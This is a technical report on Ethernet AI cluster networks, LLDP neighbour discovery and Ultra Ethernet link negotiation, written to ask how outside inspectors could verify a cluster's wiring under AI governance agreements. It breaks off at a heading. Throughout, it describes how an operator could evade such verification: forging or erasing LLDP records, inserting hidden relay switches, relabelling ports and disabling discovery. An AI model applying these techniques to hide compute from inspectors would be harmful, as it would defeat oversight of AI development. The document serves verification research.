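# Ethernet AI networks and their controllers as evidence of how an AI cluster is wired

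## What an Ethernet AI network is, and what evidence of its wiring must show

An AI cluster is a group of servers that work together on one computing job, most often training a large model. Each server holds several accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Switches and cables join the servers into a network. Many large clusters use Ethernet, the family of standards also used in offices and ordinary data centers, with switches from companies such as Arista, Cisco and NVIDIA. Network engineers call the switches and cables together the fabric. The topology is the list of the devices and of the links between their ports.

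Operators keep that list in software because, with thousands of cables, they could hardly find a faulty or misplaced one without it. The list could also help in applying several proposed or enacted AI rules, which depend on how many accelerators a company has joined together or on the speed of the connection between two groups of them. The operator's list is the obvious place to look for this information, but it is much less clear that anyone outside the company could trust it.

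### Why accelerators need a fast network

Developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of accelerators, such as GPUs. In a common arrangement, each GPU processes its own share of the data, and at every step the GPUs combine their results, usually through an exchange called all-reduce. All-reduce adds up the numbers on all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total. The next step can't start until the exchange finishes, so one slow path can idle the whole cluster. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet's main standards body, describes the resulting traffic as synchronized bursts from thousands of accelerators, a load that the designers of ordinary data center networks did not plan for.

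Inside a server, the GPUs are connected by a faster, short-range interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink or AMD's Infinity Fabric. Cisco's (2026) reference design for AMD-based clusters gives each GPU more than 1 terabyte per second to the other GPUs in its eight-GPU server, but a single 400 Gbit/s port to GPUs in other servers. That port carries 50 gigabytes per second, about a twentieth as much.

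To fill even that port, the servers have to bypass their own networking software. In conventional networking, the processor copies data from the application's memory into the operating system's buffers and then passes it to the network card, and the receiving server does the reverse. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that this path becomes a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids the bottleneck by having the network cards move data directly from one machine's memory to another's. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) is the version that runs on Ethernet, and its second revision wraps each transfer in ordinary UDP/IP packets so that standard routers can forward it. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a further technique, used in IBM's Vela cluster, that lets a GPU reach the memory of a GPU in another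 server without going through either server's main memory.

*SAKURAONE* (2026), which documents an AI cluster on open Ethernet equipment, traces the use of RoCE from a 2016 demonstration of RDMA at scale on commodity Ethernet to Meta's production networks for AI training. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (Hoefler, Roweth and colleagues, 2023) concluded that RoCE had several shortcomings at the largest scale and predicted that modernized Ethernet would replace it within a decade. A RoCE transfer works the same way whether one switch or five stand between the two network cards, so the traffic alone is a poor guide to the cabling.

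### Leaves, spines and a network of 1,024 GPUs

Most of these fabrics have two layers. Leaf switches connect to the servers, and spine switches connect the leaves to one another. In the standard layout no cable runs from leaf to leaf or from spine to spine, so a packet crosses at most three switches: a leaf, a spine and another leaf. Cisco's design rule is that the accelerator network should be non-blocking, meaning each leaf has as much capacity toward the spines as toward the servers. If all ports run at the same speed, half of a leaf's ports connect to servers and half to spines.

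An example cluster has 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, eight to a server, with one network port per GPU and 64 ports per switch. The other quantities can be calculated from these numbers.

- A leaf has 32 ports for GPUs, so 1,024 GPUs need 1,024 / 32 = 32 leaves, with 1,024 server links.
- Each leaf has 32 ports left for the spines, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 leaf-spine links.
- A spine uses all 64 of its ports for leaves, so the fabric needs 1,024 / 64 = 16 spines, with two cables between every leaf and every spine.

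That makes 2,048 links with 4,096 ends, 1,024 on network cards in the servers and 3,072 on switch ports. A link record is one device's report that a given port of its own connects to a given port on a named neighbor. If the devices at both ends of every link report it, the map will contain 4,096 link records.

Cisco's own table for 1,024 GPUs has 16 leaves and 8 spines, because its switches have 128 ports at this speed, but the cable counts are the same, with 1,024 from servers to leaves and 1,024 between switches. Using switches with more ports reduces the number of switches needed, though not the number of cables, and lets two layers connect more GPUs. A spine with *k* ports can reach at most *k* leaves, and each leaf serves *k*/2 GPUs, so two layers can connect at most *k*²/2 GPUs, which is 2,048 for 64-port switches and 8,192 for Cisco's. Larger clusters need a third layer of "super-spines",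 which requires more cables per GPU. Cisco's design for 32,768 GPUs needs 65,536 cables between switches, or two per GPU, compared with one per GPU in the smaller network.

Designers also choose which leaf each GPU plugs into. In a "rail-optimized" layout, the first GPU of every server in a group connects to one leaf, the second GPU to another leaf, and so on. The example network would then have four groups, each with 32 servers and eight leaves. The alternative puts all eight GPUs of a server on the same leaf, which allows shorter cables. Cisco notes that both layouts use the same number of switches, GPUs, network cards and transceivers.

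So counting parts does not reveal how the GPUs are wired into rails, or even whether they form one cluster or two. Suppose the operator builds one network from 512 of the GPUs, 16 leaves and 8 spines, with four cables from each leaf to each spine, and a second network the same way from the other half. The GPUs now form two separate clusters with no path between them in this fabric, but the totals are still 32 leaves, 16 spines and 2,048 cables. Only a record of which port connects to which can distinguish these two clusters from a single cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

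Technicians would have to move one end of 512 cables to get from the first arrangement to the second. The operator could instead configure the switches to block traffic between the halves, without moving any cables. That changes the logical topology, meaning the paths that the configuration allows, but not the physical topology. An administrator can undo it in seconds.

### The other networks in the same building

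The accelerator network, which Cisco calls the backend network, is one of several in an AI cluster. A frontend network connects the servers to users and to the machines that run the cluster, and often also serves as the storage network that delivers training data. A third, out-of-band network connects to the management ports of servers, switches and power units, so that administrators can still reach them when the main networks fail.

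These networks matter to an inspector because the same servers connect to all of them. In Cisco's design, a server has 3,200 Gbit/s of backend ports and 800 Gbit/s of frontend ports. The frontend is oversubscribed, so each group of 64 servers shares 4,800 Gbit/s for traffic leaving the group, or 75 Gbit/s per server. That is a small fraction of the backend's capacity but still substantial. Even the management ports add up to 21 Gbit/s per server. A perfect map of the backend fabric could therefore show two separate clusters even though the storage network connects them.

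The management network also commonly carries the reports from which monitoring software builds its map, and the operator controls this network from end to end.

### Chip, switch, operating system, controller

The term "the switch" covers several products, often from different companies. Calabria and colleagues ask testers to record the switch model, the switch chip and the operating system separately, and evidence about wiring should distinguish them too. The fourth layer is the controller, software that configures or monitors many switches and keeps a combined view of them.

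| Layer | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chip | Forwards packets between ports in hardware | Broadcom (Tomahawk), Cisco (Silicon One), NVIDIA (Spectrum) |
| Switch | Houses the chip, the ports and a small general-purpose processor | Arista, Cisco, NVIDIA, contract makers such as Celestica |
| Switch operating system | Configures the chip and runs the network protocols | Arista EOS, Cisco NX-OS, NVIDIA Cumulus Linux, SONiC (open source) |
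| Controller | Configures or monitors many switches and keeps the combined map | Arista CloudVision, Cisco Nexus Dashboard, NVIDIA NetQ |

NVIDIA and Cisco sell all four layers. Arista buys its chips, mostly from Broadcom, and an operator that runs SONiC may have no commercial controller. The chip can forward packets without the name of the device at the other end of a cable. The operating system normally gets that name through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), which devices use to send their identity and port to the device at the other end of the link. The controller then collects this information from every switch. Before a link appears on the operator's screen, the information passes through at least two layers of software that the operator can configure and, with SONiC, rewrite.

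### Why an outsider would want proof

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 Gbit/s. The government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari finds that the order relied on companies' self-reported figures, as the EU and British regimes do, and that none of the three set up an independent technical check.

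Proposed treaties set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cover any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if a network lets them work on a job together. At the draft's figure of about 989 trillion operations per second for each H100, the executive order's threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. If the example network used H100s, its computing capacity would be 64 times the treaty's limit and about one percent of the order's threshold.

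Under that draft, chips in the same building count together however they are wired. Wiring matters much more under a rule that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers. Accelerators would be grouped into "pods" with fast links inside and links between pods so slow that a large training run across them would take, for example, 100 times as long. The links out of a pod would still carry the text going in and out of a model in use. An operator who removed every backend cable between two pods but left a frontend network like Cisco's in place would miss the hundredfold target. At 75 Gbit/s per server, Cisco's frontend has about one forty-third of the backend's capacity, so even a job that did nothing but communicate would run only 43 times slower on the frontend.

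A rule of this kind is sensitive to very small omissions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients (the corrections that training makes to a model) between nominally separate clusters. For a model of 70 billion parameters, with two bytes per gradient, one full set is 140 gigabytes, which a single 400 Gbit/s cable moves in 2.8 seconds. One unreported cable out of 2,048 could therefore be enough to make two clusters work as one for some kinds of training.

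The same report, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of hardware-security and policy researchers, describes two sources for such evidence, each with a drawback. If the operator is cooperative, the easiest source is management software, which already holds detailed information about the cluster's configuration. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could depend on it, since tampering may be easy and clusters mix equipment and tools from different suppliers. The other source is the individual chips, network cards and switches. These are individually harder to corrupt, but network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them.

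### The open question of 2024, and what has happened since

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that it would be useful to verify which AI chips belong to the same cluster. They considered it an open question how remote attestation could work for disaggregated machines, whose parts sit in separate boxes, or for devices of different kinds. In remote attestation, hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key whose authority traces back to the manufacturer, so that a distant party can check what is running.

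Attestation has since expanded beyond the single chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, it covers several GPUs in one server and the encrypted links between them. For the following generation, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs. That is progress on part of the question, but 1,024 such GPUs would need fifteen racks, and the cables between racks belong to a different network, either InfiniBand or Ethernet.

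Even within the server, the evidence of wiring is incomplete. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested an eight-GPU Blackwell machine from the position of a customer who rents part of it. The customer could verify the GPUs and view the state of the links between them, but had to trust the host about the program that had set up the internal switches and the routing tables that decide where traffic may go. Yin and Wang suggest that signed routing state could fill this gap, and they leave networks between servers for later work.

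Switches today also sign less than a verifier might want. For NVLink switch systems, NVIDIA's attestation documentation lists only firmware and boot images. Checking those signatures shows that a genuine switch started with known code, but not what is plugged into it. In June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) still listed binding separate components into one trusted system as an industry challenge. Such binding would prevent an attacker from substituting a part or relaying messages from a genuine part elsewhere.

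*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) identifies a rented GPU without the manufacturer's help, using tiny differences in the time the GPU takes to reach its own memory. The method told two chips apart with 100 percent accuracy, but they were different products, which makes the task easier. The "topology" in the title is the layout inside one GPU, and the method does not cover the network. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to an entire data center and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. It also says that governments cannot mandate this, or make agreements about it, without precise standards. I think this work partly answers the 2024 question up to the edge of the rack, but does not yet answer it for the Ethernet fabric beyond.

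### The operator as adversary

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that tries to check it the verifier. Here the prover is the cluster's operator, and the claim is a topology. An outside inspector cannot assume that the operator is honest. Most network security does assume this, and treats the attacker as an intruder or a hijacked server. The operator owns the switches, has the administrator passwords and can send a technician to any cable at any time. It can edit the controller's database, install a modified operating system on a switch, give one device the name of another, or show an inspector last month's records as if they were current, and it may have a strong reason to do so.

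Two limits on the operator keep the problem from being hopeless. First, the operator cannot forge a signature without the private key, and someone with only administrator access cannot extract that key from a chip that protects it well. Second, the manufacturer that installed the key is presumed not to be colluding with the operator, unless there is reason to think otherwise. Neither limit is absolute. A government with a good laboratory may extract a key that a company could not. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries for this reason, and argues that the realistic standard is equipment that shows signs of tampering rather than equipment nobody can tamper with.

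### Four tests

Any device or program whose report about the wiring serves as evidence is a witness, and four tests apply to what it reports.

The evidence must identify the device that reported each link. A name such as "leaf-07" in a link record is weak evidence because an administrator typed it and any switch can be given that name. A signature from a key that the manufacturer placed in the hardware is much better evidence, provided it covers the link record itself. If the controller signs the map, the signature proves only that the controller held those records, and it will be valid even if a switch sent a false one.

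Adjacency means that the link is direct, with no active device between the two ports. A patch panel does not affect adjacency because it only joins two lengths of fiber. A hidden switch in the middle of a leaf-spine cable, however, could forward discovery messages unchanged, so that the two ends appear to be neighbors, while also connecting both of them to other GPUs. Comparing the records from both ends does not reveal such a relay, because the leaf and the spine each report exactly what they received and their records agree.

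I think completeness, meaning that nothing is missing, is the hardest of the four. The operator can leave out a link or an entire switch, and no signature on the remaining records will reveal it. In the example network, a missing link record leaves a visible gap because the 48 switches have 64 ports each and all 3,072 are in use. Real clusters can have idle ports. Cisco advises customers to install all the spines for their planned size at the start, and in its example, with 14 of an eventual 16 groups of servers installed, each of the 64 spines has 16 idle ports. That makes 1,024 places where an unreported cable could go. The number of ports also depends on configuration, since the same Cisco switch can offer 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s or 512 at 100 Gbit/s. Proposals to record all traffic at a cluster's boundary, such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*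 (2026), need completeness too, because the recorder has to be on every cable that crosses the boundary.

Transferability means that a third party can check the evidence later without having been there. Two switches may authenticate each other over a private session and leave no record for an inspector to examine. An inspector can check a signed link record, but only with a trust anchor (the public key from which trust in all the other keys derives) that did not come from the operator. The record also needs a reliable date, or a random number that the inspector supplied just before it was signed. Otherwise the operator can wire the network correctly once, collect 4,096 valid signatures and then move the cables.

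## LLDP: how devices announce themselves to their neighbors

Most link records begin as Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP) messages. IEEE 802.1, the working group that writes the standards for Ethernet switching, first published LLDP in 2005 as 802.1AB. The protocol is meant to fill databases of devices and of the physical topology, according to *Station and media access control connectivity discovery* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017), the international edition of the 2016 text. Bottorff and Congdon (2025) write that many vendors support LLDP and that management systems use the results to map networks. Their draft, *Using IEEE Std 802.1AB (LLDP) for IETF LSVR neighbor discovery and configuration*, would adapt LLDP to a routing protocol for data centers.

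Each device announces itself at regular intervals, and its neighbor stores the announcement without checking whether the name is correct.

### One exchange, step by step

In the example network of 1,024 GPUs, one cable runs from port 33 of a switch named leaf-07 to port 13 of spine-01. A small program on leaf-07, called the LLDP agent, keeps a local database of what port 33 should announce. The agent packs this information into a single Ethernet frame as a series of TLVs (type-length-value items), three of which are mandatory. Each TLV starts with a 7-bit type and a 9-bit length, so its value can be at most 511 bytes long.

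| TLV | What it contains | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis ID | An identifier for the device, such as a hardware (MAC) address, an IP address or a name that the administrator chose | leaf-07 |
| Port ID | An identifier for the port, such as a number or a name | 33 |
| Time to live | The number of seconds for which the information is valid | 121 |

Optional TLVs can follow, for example with the device's capabilities. Any organization can define its own.

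The leaf sends the frame to a destination address, normally 01-80-C2-00-00-0E, which the standard calls the nearest bridge address ("bridge" means an Ethernet switch in the standard). Switches that follow the standard do not forward frames with this address, so the message should go no farther than the other end of the cable. This is why OPC Foundation's *7.3.2.2 Profile Definitions*, a specification for industrial equipment, requires the address, and why engineers read an LLDP record as evidence of a direct cable. However, a hidden switch between the two devices can still forward the frame.

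LLDP also permits other destination addresses, and frames sent to some of them travel farther. Bottorff and Congdon propose a "nearest router" address that ordinary switches forward, so that two routers can find each other with a switch between them. The resulting record shows that the two routers can exchange frames, but not that one cable joins them. Whether a record is evidence of adjacency therefore depends on which address the frame used.

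When the frame arrives at spine-01, the switch's LLDP agent stores the contents in its remote database, along with the port that received the frame. The resulting record shows that port 13 of spine-01 faces port 33 of leaf-07. Spine-01 also sends its own frame to leaf-07, which stores the matching record. The two messages are independent. Nokia's documentation describes LLDP as a one-way protocol, with no way to request information from a neighbor or confirm that a message arrived.

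### Timers, and how old a record can be

By default, a port repeats its LLDP message every 30 seconds, and the information stays valid for about four intervals (Bottorff, 2025, *LLDP Between LSVR Routers*). The standard's definitions for management software, which the monitoring company Observium has put online, give the exact rule under *lldpV2PortMessageTxHoldMultiplier*. The time to live is four times the interval plus one second, or 121 seconds. The extra second means the fourth repeat can still arrive in time, so a record survives the loss of three messages in a row.

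When a new device appears or a port's information changes, the agent sends a burst of four frames, one second apart, instead of waiting for the next interval. A port shutting down in an orderly way can send a time to live of zero so that the neighbor discards the record at once.

With these defaults, a link record means that a frame containing those identifiers arrived on that port within the last 121 seconds. If a technician moves the cable, the old record can persist for up to two minutes, unless the switch clears it when the port loses its signal. A 400 Gbit/s cable can move about 6 terabytes in that time. The sender chooses how long its information remains valid. Bottorff gives 3,600 seconds as the longest interval, and with the usual multiplier of four, a record then lasts four hours. An inspector who reads a switch's remote database should therefore also check the timer settings.

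LLDP adds negligible load to the network. In the example network, 4,096 ends each send one message every 30 seconds, or about 137 messages a second across the entire fabric. Even if every frame were a full 1,500 bytes, they would total 1.6 Mbit/s, while a single port can carry 400,000 Mbit/s. If power returned to the whole cluster at once, the bursts would raise the rate to about 4,096 messages a second for a few seconds, or 64 per switch each second. Operators therefore have little reason to turn LLDP off to save capacity.

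### The multiframe extension of 2021

Originally, everything a port announced had to fit into one frame, about 1,500 bytes on ordinary Ethernet. Bottorff's *XLLDP Proposal*, an early design for a larger format, counted 30 TLVs that two IEEE committees had defined. One copy of each at maximum size would take about 2,533 bytes. Announcing router addresses through LLDP required far more space, and the only alternative to extending LLDP was a new and incompatible protocol, according to IEEE 802.1's project page for the extension, *P802.1ABdh*. The working group completed the extension, 802.1ABdh, in 2021.

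The extension adds one more TLV to the normal frame, a manifest that lists further frames. The manifest begins with an address for requests, the total size of the database and the number of further frames, which together take 10 bytes. Each further frame then has a six-byte entry: one byte for its number, one for its revision and four for a digest, a short value calculated from the frame's contents. Since a TLV can hold 511 bytes, the manifest has room for 83 entries. At 1,500 bytes per frame, a port can announce about 125 kilobytes.

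Suppose leaf-07 needs three further frames and an administrator changes an address in the second one. The leaf's next normal frame contains a manifest with a new revision number and a new digest for frame two. Spine-01 compares the manifest with its stored values and requests frame two from the leaf, which sends only that frame. The spine controls when it sends requests, so a neighbor with a large database cannot overwhelm it. If no reply comes, the spine can repeat the request. Older devices ignore the manifest and use only the first frame.

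In Bottorff's proposal, the digest is the lowest 32 bits of an MD5 hash of the frame. It detects changes but is not a signature, because MD5 needs no secret key and anyone who alters a frame can calculate the new digest and put it in the manifest. A forger who couldn't change the manifest would still need only about 4.3 billion attempts to find a different frame with the same digest, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. This hardly matters for the digest's intended purpose, which is to avoid confusion after a restart, when a switch might reuse an old frame number for new contents. Bottorff estimated the chance of an accidental match at about one in a trillion.

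A signature would also show who produced the content. The proposal left authentication to a separate project with security experts, but the extension provides more room for signatures. Bottorff's 2025 slides sketch a TLV that would hold them.

### From link records to a graph

A controller maps the network by combining the remote databases of all the switches into a graph. Each point in the graph is a device, and each line is a link with a port number at each end.

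The controller first needs the name each device announces, because the neighbors' records use that name. It can then write every record as a row of four entries: the reporting device, its port, the neighbor and the neighbor's port. Two rows describe the same link if they list the same two ends in opposite order, as (leaf-07, 33, spine-01, 13) and (spine-01, 13, leaf-07, 33) do. In the example network, the 4,096 rows should form 2,048 pairs.

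A row with no matching row from the device at the other end usually has an innocent explanation. That device may not accept LLDP messages, or the controller may have failed to reach it. Contradictory rows are more suspicious. If leaf-07 reports that its port 33 faces port 13 of spine-01, but spine-01 reports leaf-08 on that port, one of the records is out of date or contains a false identifier.

Matching pairs show that the two reports agree, but not that the cable is in the right place. To check that, the controller has to compare the records with the intended wiring plan. For example, suppose the plan connects port 1 of a leaf to spine A and port 2 to spine B, using port 1 on each spine, and a technician accidentally swaps the two plugs at the leaf.

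| Reporting port | Neighbor in the plan | Neighbor in the LLDP record |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, port 1 | Spine A, port 1 | Spine B, port 1 |
| Leaf, port 2 | Spine B, port 1 | Spine A, port 1 |
| Spine A, port 1 | Leaf, port 1 | Leaf, port 2 |
| Spine B, port 1 | Leaf, port 2 | Leaf, port 1 |

The four records form two matching pairs, so comparing the two ends of each link reveals no error, but all four records differ from the plan. A controller that tracked devices but not their ports would miss the mistake even if it had the plan, because the leaf still has one link to each spine. In the example network, such a swap would change four of the 4,096 records.

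Comparing the LLDP data with the plan is the most useful step for an operator because it shows a technician which plugs to move. It is less useful to an outside inspector because the operator also wrote the plan, so a cable that the operator wants to hide will be missing from both the plan and the LLDP data.

The operator can also make the swapped network look correct by tampering with only one of the three switches. Suppose the leaf's software exchanges the labels "1" and "2", both in the messages it sends and in its reports to the controller. All four records then match the plan, including those from the spines, which are working properly but each repeat the port number they received from the leaf.

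A device can observe only the port on which an LLDP frame arrived. It takes the neighbor's name and port number from the frame, so agreement between the two ends of a link is weaker evidence than it first appears. Swapping two port labels on one leaf does little harm, but an operator could also give two leaves each other's names. The spines would then report the false names, and an inspector who relied on an inventory of which GPUs belong to which leaf would assign both groups of GPUs to the wrong spines.

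### Links to the servers

Half of the cables in the example network have a server's network card at one end. Those links are recorded from both ends only if the server's operating system or network card runs LLDP and the controller collects the results. The controller would then have to gather records from 128 servers as well as 48 switches.

LLDP lets an administrator turn sending and receiving on or off separately for each port. Some specifications require less of end devices than of switches. The OPC Foundation's profile, for example, requires switch ports to send and receive but end devices only to send. If all the switches in the example network do both, the number of records depends heavily on the end devices' settings.

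| LLDP on the servers' network ports | Link records in total | What the map shows of the 1,024 server links |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 2,048 | Nothing |
| Send only | 3,072 | Each link, as reported by the leaf |
| Send and receive | 4,096 | Each link, as reported by both ends |

If LLDP is off on the servers, a leaf switch can detect that something is plugged into a port, but not what it is. The map of the switches could then be accurate but include no GPUs, so it could not show whether the servers follow the rail-optimized layout or which GPUs belong to which of two separate clusters.

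Even when the servers send messages, the records may need interpretation. A server in the example has eight network ports. If every network card uses its own hardware address as the chassis ID, which the standard allows, the controller will record the server as eight unrelated devices. It then needs an inventory, again from the operator, to combine them.

### What LLDP leaves unprotected

An ordinary LLDP frame contains nothing that proves who sent it. The chassis ID can be any text of up to 255 bytes, so a laptop plugged into a leaf can announce itself as spine-01, and the leaf will store that name. Researchers have used this weakness to put false links into controllers' maps.

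A sender can erase records as well as invent them. According to Nokia's documentation, a time to live of zero applies to the identifier in the message. A device hidden in the middle of a cable could therefore send one end a frame with the other end's chassis ID and port ID and a time to live of zero. The receiver would drop the real record until the next genuine message arrived. An operator can hide a link more easily by turning off LLDP on both ports. The switches will still carry traffic over the cable, but neither will have a record of its neighbor.

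The software that reads LLDP messages is a further weakness, because it has to process frames from whatever is at the other end of the cable before it can know what that device is. Each TLV states its own length, and a program that uses a wrong length without checking it may read or write outside the memory it has reserved. A malformed frame could then crash the agent or, worse, let the sender run its own code on the switch. If the agent on a spine in the example network crashed, the 32 leaves connected to it would discard their 64 records of it within about two minutes, and the spine's own 64 records would become unavailable. The 64 links would disappear from the controller's map while still carrying traffic. An operator who had removed records on purpose could blame such a crash.

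The standard discusses security in connection with the databases. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards institute, includes a clause titled "Security considerations for LLDP base MIB module". A MIB, or management information base, is the set of values that monitoring software can read or change on a device. This emphasis goes back to the first edition. In IEEE's *Proposed Disposition of Ballot Comments on P802.1AB/D8* (2004), a reviewer asked for security sections to accompany two further MIBs, and the editors agreed. Restricting access to a database protects the records a switch has stored, but it does not stop the switch from recording a false name that arrives in a frame.

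IEEE 802.1 leaves the protection of LLDP frames to other standards. In May 2026, PI (2026), the organization behind the PROFINET industrial network, asked for an official statement on how to secure protocols such as LLDP, warning that attackers could use them to gain access. IEEE 802.1 replied by pointing to MACsec, which encrypts and authenticates Ethernet frames on a single link, and added that devices may need some unprotected communication when they power up and obtain their keys. In a statement to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's main protocols, IEEE 802.1 also referred to MACsec and to its standards for access control and device identity. Bottorff and Congdon's 2025 draft, which would have routers configure themselves from LLDP messages, has an empty section for security considerations.

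The next edition of the LLDP standard is unlikely to change this. IEEE 802.1 has been revising it since 2024, and the group's *P802.1AB-2016-Revision* describes the work as merging earlier amendments and making corrections. In July 2026 the group's chair asked the parent committee to send the draft on for final review, noting that the project "is not intended to provide any new functionality" (Parsons 2026, *LMSC Consent Agenda 17 July 2026*).

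## Ultra Ethernet: what the specification negotiates and what it authenticates

In Ultra Ethernet, a set of extensions to Ethernet for AI and scientific computing, ports use LLDP both to identify their neighbors and to agree on how to prevent data loss between them. The designers have added their own items to LLDP messages for this purpose. They have also written an encryption scheme for these networks, but it protects only traffic between network cards and leaves LLDP messages unauthenticated.

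### The consortium and its specification

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium is a standards organization under the Linux Foundation. BTW Media dates its founding to July 2023, and Lockwood, in *Ultra Ethernet*, lists nine founding members: AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Eviden, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) gives an overview of the first version of the specification. Its authors include contributors from OpenAI, as well as Paul Bottorff, who proposed the larger format for LLDP messages.

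The specification is more than 560 pages long and covers everything from the software library that applications use down to the signals on the cable. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium has published three updates since the first version and lists 1.0.3 as the current one.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 11, 2025 | First public release |
| 1.0.1 | September 5, 2025 | Clarifications and a correction to congestion control |
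| 1.0.2 | January 28, 2026 | Further corrections to congestion control and to the sample code for deriving encryption keys |
| 1.0.3 | July 16, 2026 | Faster signaling (200 Gbit/s per lane), a new "Negotiation CP type", and corrections to the link and transport layers |

### Link-layer retry and credit-based flow control

Noise on a cable occasionally corrupts a frame. In ordinary Ethernet, the receiving port discards the frame, and the network cards at the two ends of the path must detect the loss and resend the data. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.1* (2025) gives an example with 100,000 links at 400 Gbit/s, in which ten barely acceptable links cause an error about every six seconds. Link-layer retry (LLR) repairs such errors on the link where they occur. The sending port gives each frame a 20-bit sequence number and keeps a copy. The receiving port acknowledges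 the frames that arrive and, if a number is missing, requests a replay of the unacknowledged frames. A timer starts the replay if this request is lost.

Opsasnick's *Overview of UEC Link Layer Retry (LLR) and Credit-Based Flow Control (CBFC)* points out that LLR does not help when a frame arrives intact but the receiver has no room for it. To prevent this, the receiver usually sends a pause message when its buffer is nearly full, but the buffer can still overflow if engineers have underestimated how much data is already on the cable. With CBFC, the sender instead tracks the free space in the receiver's buffer, in units called credits, and transmits only when it has enough of them. The receiver returns credits as it empties the buffer. If engineers underestimate the cable's delay, the link runs below full speed but loses no data. A port can have up to 32 virtual channels, and the operator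 can choose which of them use credits.

### How two ports agree on link-layer retry

Link-layer retry (LLR) and credit-based flow control (CBFC) are optional, and each works only if both ends of the link use it. The consortium therefore defined its own LLDP item for each, the Options TLV for LLR and the CBFC TLV for credits. Ports must send these to the nearest bridge address, and ordinary switches do not forward frames sent to that address.

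The Options TLV has two fields for LLR. LLR-W ("wanted") has the value 3 if the port's settings ask for retry in both directions and 0 if they do not. LLR-E ("enabled") changes from 0 to 1 when the port turns the feature on. On the cable between leaf-07 and spine-01, the negotiation goes as follows:

1. Both ports announce LLR-W = 3 and LLR-E = 0.
2. When a port receives LLR-W = 3 from its neighbor, it sets its own LLR-E to 1 and announces the change.
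3. Each port waits until it has also received LLR-E = 1 before it begins to use LLR.
4. The port hardware then sends an initialization message with a starting sequence number, and the neighbor echoes it.

This exchange provides slightly better evidence than plain LLDP, in which a device cannot confirm that its messages have arrived. If leaf-07 receives LLR-E = 1, its announcement has probably reached whatever is answering. But the flag contains no name and can be sent without knowing a secret, so leaf-07 cannot tell whether the answer came from spine-01.

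### How they agree on credits, and what happens when they disagree

Ports negotiate credits separately for each direction and each virtual channel. For traffic from leaf-07 to spine-01, the spine is the receiver and starts the exchange.

| Step | Port | Flag it sets in the CBFC TLV | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spine-01 | R_VC_Want | Requests credits for this channel and gives the size of its buffer |
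| 2 | Leaf-07 | S_VC_RTS | Has configured the channel and is ready to send |
| 3 | Spine-01 | R_VC_RTR | Is ready to receive, so leaf-07 can start using credits |

If one port sends no Options TLV, or sends any LLR-W value other than 3, the other port leaves LLR off and the link works as ordinary Ethernet. Disagreements about credits are more complicated because the two ports have to count in compatible units. The sender can report that it does not support the receiver's buffer units, a requested channel, the total number of credits or the limit for one channel. It can also report that the two ends assign packets to channels differently, in which case they would count credits for different packets and the link could lose data even with CBFC on.

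According to Xena Networks' *Link Negotiation*, a manual for network test equipment, a port that stops receiving LLDP messages treats its neighbor as lacking Ultra Ethernet's link features. An operator who turned off LLDP to hide a cable would therefore also lose LLR and CBFC on that cable. This is only a small deterrent, because the specification lets administrators bypass the negotiation and configure both features by hand.

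The consortium expects controllers to use these announcements too. The specification suggests that management software can map the topology and the features available on each link, then find paths that support those features. Such a map would be more detailed than one built from plain LLDP, but its link records would be no harder to forge.

### What link-layer retry could reveal about a hidden switch

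LLR could expose a simple relay by accident. If an ordinary switch in the middle of the cable copied LLDP frames from one side to the other, leaf-07 and spine-01 would agree to use LLR. But their initialization messages would not get through, because the port hardware sends them as eight-byte signals between or inside frames, and a switch forwards only frames. Both ports would keep sending initialization messages without receiving an echo. Depending on their settings, they would discard the frames that need LLR, hold them back or send them without protection. The specification defines counters for initialization messages and echoes, so the failure would be visible in the ports' statistics.

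A hidden switch that supports LLR could avoid this by answering the messages itself and running LLR separately on each side. Timing would not reliably expose it either. Each initialization message contains a 16-bit value that the neighbor must return, which lets the sender measure the round trip. A switch halfway along the cable would reply too soon, but it could add a delay to imitate the full length, because the reply requires no secret key. The operator could also turn LLR off at both ends. Working LLR is some evidence that nobody else has installed a crude relay, but very weak evidence that the operator has not hidden a switch.

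### The "Negotiation CP type" of version 1.0.3

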